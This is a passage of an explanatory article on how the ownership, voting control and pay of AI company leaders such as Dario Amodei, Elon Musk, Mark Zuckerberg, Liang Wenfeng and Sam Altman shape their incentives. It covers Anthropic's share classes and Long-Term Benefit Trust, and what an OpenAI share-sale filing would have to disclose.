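Outsiders can't yet tell whether the founders will give away the rest. A lockup agreement restricts what they can do with their shares for up to a year after the offering, although it frees a portion after about six months. If they have given little by the summer of 2027, that will be only weak evidence that they won't give away the rest, but it will be strong evidence if they have still given little by 2030.

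### One founder's stake before and after the pledge

Amodei owned about 240.6 million shares on 30 September 2026, not counting those in the donor-advised funds. After he has given away 80%, the value of what he keeps is:

value kept = number of shares × share price × (1 − 0.8)

Investors paid the equivalent of $58.90 a share in Anthropic's last private funding round, in the spring of 2026. On 18 November the company priced its initial public offering at $83 a share, which valued it at about $1.5 trillion. The shares closed at $87.64 on 23 November.

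| Share price | Amodei's stake | Amount pledged | Amount he would keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| $58.90 (private round) | $14.2 billion | $11.3 billion | $2.8 billion |
| $83.00 (public offering) | $20.0 billion | $16.0 billion | $4.0 billion |
| $87.64 (23 November) | $21.1 billion | $16.9 billion | $4.2 billion |

These figures are slightly too high because the share count includes about 2.2 million options that he would have to pay to exercise. He may also have sold some shares in the offering, since the filing named all seven founders as possible sellers.

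Even if Amodei kept his promise in full, his remaining Anthropic shares would be worth about as much as Forbes's May 2026 estimate of Altman's total wealth. He would be much less wealthy than he is now, but he would still have a large financial stake in the company. If a safety delay cut Anthropic's value by 10%, he would lose about $420 million on the shares he kept.

The charities would lose too, about $1.7 billion. A donor who cares what the money will do has a reason to want a high share price, perhaps a stronger one than a shareholder who would spend the money on personal luxuries. The pledge changes who benefits from Anthropic's success, but it may not much reduce the founders' desire for that success.

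### What the founders keep when they give shares away

People who give away ordinary shares lose the votes that come with them, but Anthropic's founders have arranged to keep most of their votes if they give shares away.

When Anthropic went public, it issued a single Class F share to the Founder LLC, whose members are the seven founders. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), this share carries 50.1% of the vote on matters put to stockholders generally, and no economic rights. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, adds that Anthropic can't dilute it by issuing new stock. The filing states that buyers of the public shares generally won't be able to affect the outcome of any vote.

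To stay in the LLC, a founder must keep at least 2% of the Class A (ordinary voting) shares they held at the time of the offering. As Sataua points out, a founder could give away 98% of those shares and still help decide how the controlling share votes. The seven founders together own about 10% of Anthropic. If they all went down to the minimum, they would own about 0.2% and still have a majority of the general vote. A founder whose shares carried ten votes each, as Musk's do at SpaceX, would need to own a little more than 9% of the company to have a majority.

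Amodei has already given 4.6 million shares to donor-advised funds, but he still votes them under proxy agreements.

The founders will also have a large say in where the money goes. They could give through private foundations, which they might run themselves, or through more donor-advised funds. A donor-advised fund is an account at a charity. The donor gives up ownership of the money and recommends grants, which the charity normally makes. The law does not require the account to pay out a minimum amount each year, so a founder could fulfil the pledge by putting money into one and then take decades to recommend grants.

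At the offering price, 80% of the seven founders' shares was worth $112 billion. Americans gave $617 billion to all charities in 2025, so the founders will direct the equivalent of more than two months of the country's giving. They may direct it very well, but deciding which diseases, universities or causes receive $112 billion is a form of power, and the founders keep it under the pledge.

Anthropic itself has also put 5% of its stock, worth about $74 billion on 23 November, into a Public Benefit Fund that it owns outright. It has promised to explain later how the fund will work. Until it does, outsiders can't tell how much influence the founders will have over the grants.

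### Why the founders might want the votes

The founders' explanation in the filing is that they are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". There is a reasonable argument behind this. After the even split, each founder owned about 1.4% of Anthropic, and public shareholders could easily have outvoted all seven of them. If those shareholders had wanted Anthropic to release models faster and test them less, the founders could have done little to stop them.

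The Class F share also limits each founder's individual power. If most of the founders can't agree on how to vote it, its votes split the same way as the Class A shares. Amodei therefore needs at least three of the other six to agree with him, though one of the six is his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president and board chair. The share disappears once the LLC has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. Unlike the structure Brockman and Sutskever objected to in 2017, this one could not leave one man with absolute control.

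Even so, the founders promised in January to give away most of their money and by September were seeking a majority of the general vote, as Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) reported. The pledge suggests that getting rich is not their main aim, but the Class F share suggests that they do want control. They may have good reasons for wanting it, but the pledge is not evidence that they are indifferent to it.

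### The trust that elects most of the directors

The main check on the founders is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic. The trust holds a single Class T share, which lets it elect and remove four of the company's seven directors. The founders have a majority in the general vote, which decides the other three.

| Class of share | Who holds it | Economic rights | Votes |
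|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, employees and the founders | Yes | One per share, but never more than 49.9% of the general vote in total |
| F | The founders' LLC | No | 50.1% of the general vote |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | No | Elects and removes four of seven directors |
| E | Employees other than the founders | No | Certain limited matters only |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | Yes | None, except where the law requires them |

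If the trustees lost confidence in Amodei, they could fill their four seats with people who agreed with them, and those four could outvote the other three and dismiss him. The founders couldn't use the Class F share to stop this, because it carries no vote on the trust's seats.

In October the trust had filled four of its five seats. Its chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative. The others were Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank, the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke, and the Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs. All four have careers and reputations that don't depend on Anthropic, which should make it easier for them to say no, but none of them is known mainly for work on AI safety. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

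Existing trustees choose new ones by majority vote. According to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner 2026), trustees serve one-year terms, which they can renew without limit, and must give advance notice of appointments to the board's nominating committee, where Daniela Amodei sits. Stock exchange rules would normally require independent directors on that committee, but *Who controls powerful AI?* (KSL) explains that Anthropic is exempt because the trust's power over the board makes it a "controlled company". The notice requirement doesn't give the committee a veto, but it means that one of the founders will know in advance about appointments to the trust that supervises them.

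The trustees have not always used their power. In early October, *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) pointed out that one of the four board seats they fill had been empty since a director resigned in May. The trust had elected only three of the six remaining directors, and Anthropic's charter let the chief executive break a tie unless he had a conflict of interest. Because the trustees hadn't filled the seat, the directors they had elected were not a majority on ordinary business for about five months.

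### What could override the trust

When Anthropic announced the trust in 2023, it said that large enough supermajorities of stockholders could change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. It called this a failsafe, which is a fair description, since the trustees choose their own successors and nobody else could correct them if they went badly wrong. But it did not publish the trust agreement. A writer called loops searched the company's charter as it stood before the public offering, found no way for stockholders to override the trust, and concluded that the terms must be in the unpublished agreement.

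Mowshowitz concluded from the registration statement that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees join them. Employees have their own Class E shares for certain votes, and Business Standard describes these shares as tie-breakers on some corporate issues.

Anthropic's employees would also have the informal leverage that OpenAI's staff used in November 2023 to get Altman back. On Mowshowitz's reading, they could vote with the founders to weaken the body that caused the trouble. They have a lot of money at stake. Even the shares they have promised to charity were worth about $23 billion in November.

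The founders can't overrule the trust on their own, however, because they need employees' support. Some employees might well side with the trustees, especially if the trustees explained their reasons, which OpenAI's directors failed to do. The trust seems likely to be a strong check on a chief executive only if he has lost the confidence of his staff.

Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI*, asks who would "get to say no" if commercial pressure and the mission conflicted. No public dispute has tested this so far. Sarah Kreps, director of Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told the Associated Press that the real test will come when the public benefit "becomes costly" (carried by ABC News as *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, 2026). She was speaking about the company's mission, but her point applies equally to the trust.

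### Musk's request for more votes at Tesla

Musk doesn't deny wanting control. He says that he wants it for reasons other than money.

On 15 January 2024 Musk wrote on his social network, X, that he was uncomfortable making Tesla a leader in AI and robotics unless he had about 25% of the votes, which would be "enough to be influential, but not so much that I can't be overturned". Without that share, he wrote, he would prefer to build such products elsewhere. If all shareholders voted, his opponents would need two thirds of the remaining shares to outvote him when he had 25%, and about 59% when he had 15%.

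He added that he would be fine with a second class of shares that gave him the votes, but had heard that Tesla couldn't create one after going public. This is the best evidence for his account of his motives, because such shares would have given him influence without making him any richer.

In September 2025 Tesla's board proposed the largest pay award in corporate history, a grant to Elon Musk of about 424 million shares, roughly 12% of the company, in twelve parts. To earn each part, he has to bring Tesla to a certain market value and meet a target for sales, profits or products. The last part requires a market value of $8.5 trillion. At that value, 12% of Tesla would be worth about $1 trillion. Shareholders approved the award on 6 November 2025 with more than 75% of the votes cast.

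While Tesla's shareholders were considering his proposed pay award, Musk wrote that it was not about compensation but about having enough influence to ensure safety if Tesla built millions of robots. On a call with investors in October 2025, he said he wasn't going to spend the money, and that he wanted "a strong influence" over what he called a robot army, though not control.

It would be a mistake to dismiss this out of hand.

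Musk was already the richest person in the world, and another trillion dollars would hardly change how he lives. He had also named the same figure as his minimum at OpenAI in 2017.

But his account has two problems. Musk's share of Tesla was low partly because he had sold billions of dollars' worth of its stock in 2022, the year he bought Twitter (now X), so he evidently valued a social network more than votes at Tesla then. And if the money didn't matter to him, he could have promised to give away the new shares' economic value while keeping their votes, much as Anthropic's founders have done, but he made no such promise when he asked for the award.

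In 2024 he wrote that he should be influential at Tesla but that others should be able to overturn him. His position at SpaceX is harder to reconcile with that. He has more than 80% of the votes at SpaceX, which took over xAI, his AI company, in February 2026. Others therefore can't overturn him at the company that builds his most advanced AI models.

### Musk's promise about damages from OpenAI

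Musk made a different kind of disclaimer in his unsuccessful lawsuit against OpenAI, saying he wanted any damages to go to OpenAI's charity and not to himself. With $130 billion or more at stake, he was giving up a large sum, at least on paper.

OpenAI replied that Musk had wanted control all along, and his other requests give that claim some support. Removing Altman and Brockman or undoing the restructuring would have hurt OpenAI, a direct competitor of his own AI company, in which he owned a very large stake.

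Musk stood to gain from winning even if he received no damages, so his promise doesn't show that he was disinterested. It may still have been sincere. He may have believed that the charity was the victim, and if so, it was the right place to send the money.

### Zuckerberg and Liang

Mark Zuckerberg has taken a salary of one dollar a year from Meta since 2013. In his letter to investors before the company went public in 2012, he wrote, "we don't build services to make money; we make money to build better services." The salary is weak evidence for that claim, since research suggests that very rich people with large shareholdings are the most likely to accept one-dollar salaries. Meta also reported spending about $27 million on his behalf in 2024, mostly for security and private flights.

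According to Meta's 2025 proxy statement, Zuckerberg had about 61% of the votes with roughly 13% of the shares, because most of his shares carry ten votes each. In December 2015 he and his wife, Priscilla Chan, promised to give away 99% of their shares during their lives. A few months later the company proposed a new class of non-voting shares, which he could have given away without weakening his control. Shareholders sued, and the company dropped the plan in 2017. Zuckerberg said the share price had risen enough for him to fund his philanthropy and keep voting control for twenty years or more.

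The Class F share let Anthropic's founders keep their votes despite promising to give away a fortune. Zuckerberg had faced the same problem at Meta a decade earlier, and he kept his votes too. However, he holds them alone, and Meta has no equivalent of Anthropic's trust.

Liang Wenfeng made his money from High-Flyer, a hedge fund that uses AI to trade, and used it to fund DeepSeek. In a July 2024 interview with the Chinese outlet 36Kr, he said that DeepSeek priced its models to make only a small profit and that its goal was AGI. He also said that its problem was the shortage of advanced chips, and had never been money. DeepSeek's behavior at the time fit these claims fairly well, since it charged very little and let anyone download its models. That is not an obvious way to maximize profit, though it is a good way to gain influence quickly.

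According to Chinese company records that the press reported in early 2025, Liang owned about 84% of DeepSeek, directly and through other firms. With that much ownership, no investor could make him pursue profit or restrain him if he used that freedom badly. The Chinese government could restrain him, as it has other technology founders, but it would do so for its own reasons.

### The leaders compared

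The figures below come from different dates between 2024 and 2026, and the stakes in private companies are estimates.

| Leader | Pay | Shares | Votes | Outside interests | Claim or promise | Who can remove him |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | $66,000 in 2024 | None in his own name; an interest through Y Combinator | His vote as a director | About $2.6 billion in companies that have dealt with OpenAI | Told the Senate he had no equity in OpenAI | OpenAI's other directors |
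| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | Nearly $18 million in 2025 | About 1.4%, worth $21 billion | One of seven founders who share 50.1% of the general vote | No major ones reported | To give away 80% of his Anthropic shares; he can revoke this | The directors, four of whom the trust elects |
| Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX | No salary at Tesla; a share award worth up to about $1 trillion | About 15% of Tesla and 42% of SpaceX | About 15% at Tesla, more than 80% at SpaceX | Each company is an outside interest for the other | Wants influence over Tesla's robots, not money; OpenAI damages to go to its charity | Tesla's directors; at SpaceX, directors whom his own votes elect |
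| Mark Zuckerberg, Meta | $1 salary, plus about $27 million in security, travel and other costs | About 13% | About 61% | His and his wife's philanthropic company | To give away 99% of his shares during his life | Directors whom his own votes elect |
| Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek | Not public | About 84% in early 2025 | A large majority | The hedge fund High-Flyer | Says the goal is AGI, not large profits | No other shareholder |

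## June to December 2026: plans to sell shares to the public and Altman's regret

Outsiders know a lot about what Amodei, Musk and Zuckerberg own because their companies sell shares to the public and have to publish their leaders' holdings. OpenAI doesn't sell shares to the public, and much of what outsiders know about Altman's interests came out in Musk's lawsuit. On 8 June 2026, three weeks after Musk lost, OpenAI announced a first step towards a public share sale.

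### The confidential filing and the delay

OpenAI had confidentially sent the SEC a draft registration statement, which lets the agency's staff comment before the public sees the document. The company had not decided on timing, according to Associated Press' *‘We expect it to leak so we’re just announcing it’* (2026). OpenAI said "it may be a while" because some of its plans would probably be easier to carry out as a private company. Altman had wanted OpenAI to stay private in 2023, but by autumn 2025 he was calling a public offering the "most likely path", given how much capital the company needed.

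Altman was more definite on 11 September, a few days after an Anthropic employee publicly warned that AI companies were "gambling with our lives". *Sam Altman addresses AI doomsday fears in new interview* (Shontell, 2026) reports that he called the offering "ill-timed" given the safety concerns and said it would not take place until 2027. *Sam Altman says OpenAI won't go public in 2026* (Revell, 2026) described the plans as on hold. In late October, the newsletter writer Parekh still expected OpenAI to go public in 2027 (*AI*, 2026).

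Safety may well have been OpenAI's main reason for waiting, but the company also had commercial reasons. Nate Elliott, an analyst at the research firm Emarketer, told the Associated Press in June that this was a "precarious moment" for OpenAI, which seemed to be losing its early lead to Google and Anthropic. A company in that position might prefer to sell shares after a few better quarters. But Elliott also said that OpenAI had few other places to find the capital it needed, which was a reason not to wait.

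Altman bore little of that cost because he had no shares to sell. He also told Shontell that he would have no problem standing up to investors if he needed to pause or stop AI development. Having no shares should make that easier, but he has not yet done so publicly.

The delay also gives OpenAI longer before it has to publish details of Altman's interests, though there is no evidence that he wanted the delay for that reason. Outsiders may not have long to study the full filing once it is published. Anthropic announced its confidential filing on 1 June, published the full document on 26 October and priced its shares on 18 November, which left 23 days to read it before the sale.

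### What OpenAI would have to publish

The most relevant SEC disclosure rules are Item 402, which covers executives' pay and share awards, Item 403, which covers who owns and votes the shares, and Item 404, which covers related-party deals above $120,000. Anthropic's filing shows the kind of information that the first two make public.

Under Item 402, a company reports what its top executives received in salary, bonuses, shares and options. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic IPO filing shows CEO Dario Amodei earned $18M last year*, reports that most of Amodei's pay for 2025 came as stock and options. In July 2026 his salary and his sister Daniela's each doubled to $1.4 million. Anthropic's board had also committed to give them restricted stock units, which turn into shares once certain conditions are met. Some units required them to stay at the company, and others were tied to the public offering.

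That last disclosure is the most relevant to Altman. If OpenAI's board had promised him shares, the company would have to disclose the promise in the filing, even if he had not yet received any shares. It could probably leave out a grant that the directors had only discussed. The SEC's November proposal to loosen its pay rules would not change this.

Pay figures also depend heavily on how one counts shares. Sundar Pichai's reported pay for running Alphabet, Google's parent company, was $10.9 million in 2025, but Stanciuc puts it at $213.9 million on a measure that includes changes in the value of stock he hadn't fully earned. The two measures would give the same number for a chief executive with a small salary and no stock.

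Item 403 requires a table of the shares that directors, top executives and large shareholders beneficially own, meaning they can vote or sell them. Lichtenberg shows that Daniela Amodei's total includes about 264,500 options and stock units that belong to her spouse, and that Dario Amodei's includes shares he has already given to charitable accounts, because he still votes them. Anthropic's table leaves out Benjamin Mann, who has been at the company since it began and is often called a co-founder, so his stake remains private.

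Altman's row in such a table could well be blank. A passive interest in a fund doesn't normally count as beneficial ownership, and Y Combinator would appear only if it held more than 5% of a class of voting shares. Y Combinator's stake in OpenAI is 0.6%, according to the only available estimate. OpenAI could therefore follow the rule and still publish a table that omits Altman's interest through Y Combinator, as his Senate testimony did. It could easily add a footnote about the interest, and would be wise to, since it already discloses it on its website.

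### Altman's deals with other companies

Disclosures under Item 404 would probably reveal more about Altman than those under the other two rules. For each deal the rule covers, OpenAI would have to name the person with an interest and give the approximate value of both the deal and that person's interest. Chang (2026), in *OpenAI IPO filing exposes US$665bn spending web and Altman conflict risks*, expected the filing to bring closer scrutiny of OpenAI's related-party deals and Altman's personal investments.

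The exception for stakes below 10% would remove several of the companies that Musk's lawyer listed in court. Here is how the rules would probably apply if OpenAI published its filing in 2027:

| Altman's interest | Would OpenAI have to report it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A share award the board has agreed | Yes | It counts as pay |
| His interest through Y Combinator | Probably not | He doesn't control how the fund votes or sells |
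| The Helion agreements of 2024 and 2026 | Yes, if worth more than $120,000 | He owns about a third of Helion |
| Deals with Stripe and Cerebras | Probably not | His stakes seem to be far below 10% |
| Deals with Retro Biosciences | Unclear | The value of his stake is public, but its percentage isn't |
| The 2024 Reddit deal | Probably not | He seems to have owned less than 10% of Reddit |
| A deal he proposed and OpenAI dropped | No | The rule covers actual deals and ones still under consideration |

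The 10% test adds together the holdings of everyone the rule covers. Brockman has stakes in two start-ups that Altman backed, so the two men could together hold more than 10% of a company even if neither did alone.

An S-1 covers the last three full financial years, so a filing in 2027 would normally go back to the start of 2024. It would cover both Helion agreements but not Altman's request to the board in late 2022 to explore working with Helion. If the offering were delayed until 2028, the filing might also leave out the 2024 agreement, unless OpenAI was still doing business under it.

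OpenAI would also have to describe how it reviews related-party deals and identify any reported deal that did not go through the required review. That would answer part of what the House Oversight Committee asked in May about the audit committee. The rules don't require a company to say when an executive's recusal began, who first suggested a deal, or whether employees felt free to object to it. Those were the most troubling questions about Helion, and answering them would probably take another lawsuit or an official inquiry.

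Publication would not mean that the SEC had checked the answers, either. Anthropic's filing has a warning on its cover that no regulator has "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy of this prospectus". But investors can sue over false statements in a prospectus, so a company's lawyers have good reason to be careful. OpenAI's lawyers would be unlikely to describe Altman's financial position in just one short sentence about equity.

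### The interview with Vanity Fair

Altman recorded an interview with Mark Guiducci, Vanity Fair's global editorial director, on the same day he told Fortune that the offering would have to wait. The magazine published the interview on 5 October and disclosed on air that its parent company, Condé Nast, has a content deal with OpenAI, though Guiducci's questions weren't especially gentle.

According to Dina, Guiducci asked whether selling shares to the public would change the soul of the company. Altman said that a nonprofit would still govern OpenAI, and that the company would remind anyone thinking of buying shares that the mission came first. He also said that OpenAI was ready to grow revenue more slowly than it could. Guiducci asked what would happen if OpenAI missed its profit targets and the share price fell. "Then it falls," Altman said. "Maybe it falls a lot, I don't know."

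Most chief executives would find that harder to say because they would personally lose a lot of money. Altman doesn't have that worry, which is an advantage in a leader who may have to put safety ahead of profit, so it is odd that he said in the same interview that he regretted having no shares.

Altman confirmed that he had no direct equity in OpenAI, only "this tiny, tiny sliver of exposure" through an old Y Combinator investment. This was more complete than his answer to the Senate in 2023, since he mentioned the indirect stake without a lawyer raising it first. But if by "exposure" he meant every way he might gain from OpenAI's success, he left out Helion, which could become much more valuable if OpenAI bought its electricity.

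Altman said that not taking shares was a mistake because most people see such things differently from him. He said that having no equity had "weirdly" turned out to be a "big trust-destroying thing". Money used to motivate him a lot and he still liked nice things, he added, but there was no more "stuff" he wanted, which was why he wished he had just taken the stock.

In the last part, Altman probably meant that refusing shares had gained him nothing, although wanting nothing more sounds like a reason to refuse them. Shares would not have changed how he lived, and turning them down had made people suspicious. The first point is easy to believe, since Fortune put his wealth at $3.3 billion in August.

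### Whether having no shares destroyed trust

Altman's remark is most naturally read as a comment on how people interpret incentives. Investors understand founders who want to get rich and can roughly predict what they will do, but they find it harder to predict a founder who turns down billions of dollars. Some investors had worried about this by 2023, and by 2024 they were pressing him to take a stake, as Goldman and colleagues reported.

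Altman exaggerated the effect, though. The newsletter writers who praised him after the Senate hearing trusted him more because he had no equity. His lack of equity seems to have reassured some people and unsettled others, perhaps depending on whether they were thinking about his character or their own money.

The distrust also had some basis, since a leader who gives up the usual reward may want another one, such as power. Altman also left out his own part in the problem. In May, Musk's lawyer challenged him over his incomplete answer to the Senate and his stakes in companies that deal with OpenAI, not over his lack of shares. Altman could have avoided the first challenge by owning shares openly or by giving a fuller answer in 2023. Owning shares in OpenAI would not have removed the conflict over Helion.

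### Whether he was making a case for a grant

The regret would also be useful to Altman if he wanted shares before OpenAI goes public. He could present a grant as the correction of an old mistake, and Anthropic's awards to the Amodeis show that a board may tie new shares to an offering. In 2024 he denied that he was about to receive a "giant equity stake", as Quiroz-Gutierrez reported. He also told staff then that there were good reasons for him not to take equity, but by September 2026 he was giving a reason why he should have taken it.

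Still, Altman was talking about the past, and in Dina's account he did not ask for anything. He had been in a strong position to get shares since his return in 2023 but still had none in his own name. Publicly calling his earlier choice a mistake would also be a clumsy way to prepare for a grant, because it invites the suspicion that he is seeking one.

If OpenAI gives him shares, the amount should help show what he meant. A stake of 0.01% would be worth about $85 million at the $852 billion valuation. That would give him an ordinary financial interest in the company and end the awkward questions. The 7% stake the press reported in 2024 would be far more than he needed to seem normal. He could also take a large stake and promise most of it to charity, as Anthropic's founders did.

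Altman's regret is a weak argument for a large grant, because shares he received now would carry none of the risk he would have taken by accepting them in 2019.

### Whether he does it for power

Guiducci then asked Altman whether he did it for power. Altman said this "would be closer to true". He said no other job in the world was as interesting or had as much impact, and that he wanted to leave a mark.

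By "closer" Altman presumably meant closer than money, which they had just been discussing, so this was not a plain yes. The answer also fits what he said in 2023, when Robison reported that he got other "selfish" benefits from the work, among which he named impact and access. He had given much the same account of himself for three years, but he now partly accepted the word "power".

That makes the answer fairly credible. Saying no would have been easy and more flattering, and Altman had every reason to say it after a lawyer spent part of May portraying him as untrustworthy. He may simply have been tired of giving an answer that people didn't believe. But he quickly moved from talking about power to talking about impact, which is different. A scientist who discovers a vaccine has an enormous impact without being able to tell anyone what to do. The head of an AI company has both, so outsiders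 can't easily tell which one he would keep if he had to choose.

In a statement on 8 June, the day OpenAI announced its filing, Altman wrote that the company was entering a phase that involved a "broad distribution of power", and that everyone should have the chance of a meaningful share in the prosperity AI creates. He could sincerely want both and also want to be the person who brings them about.
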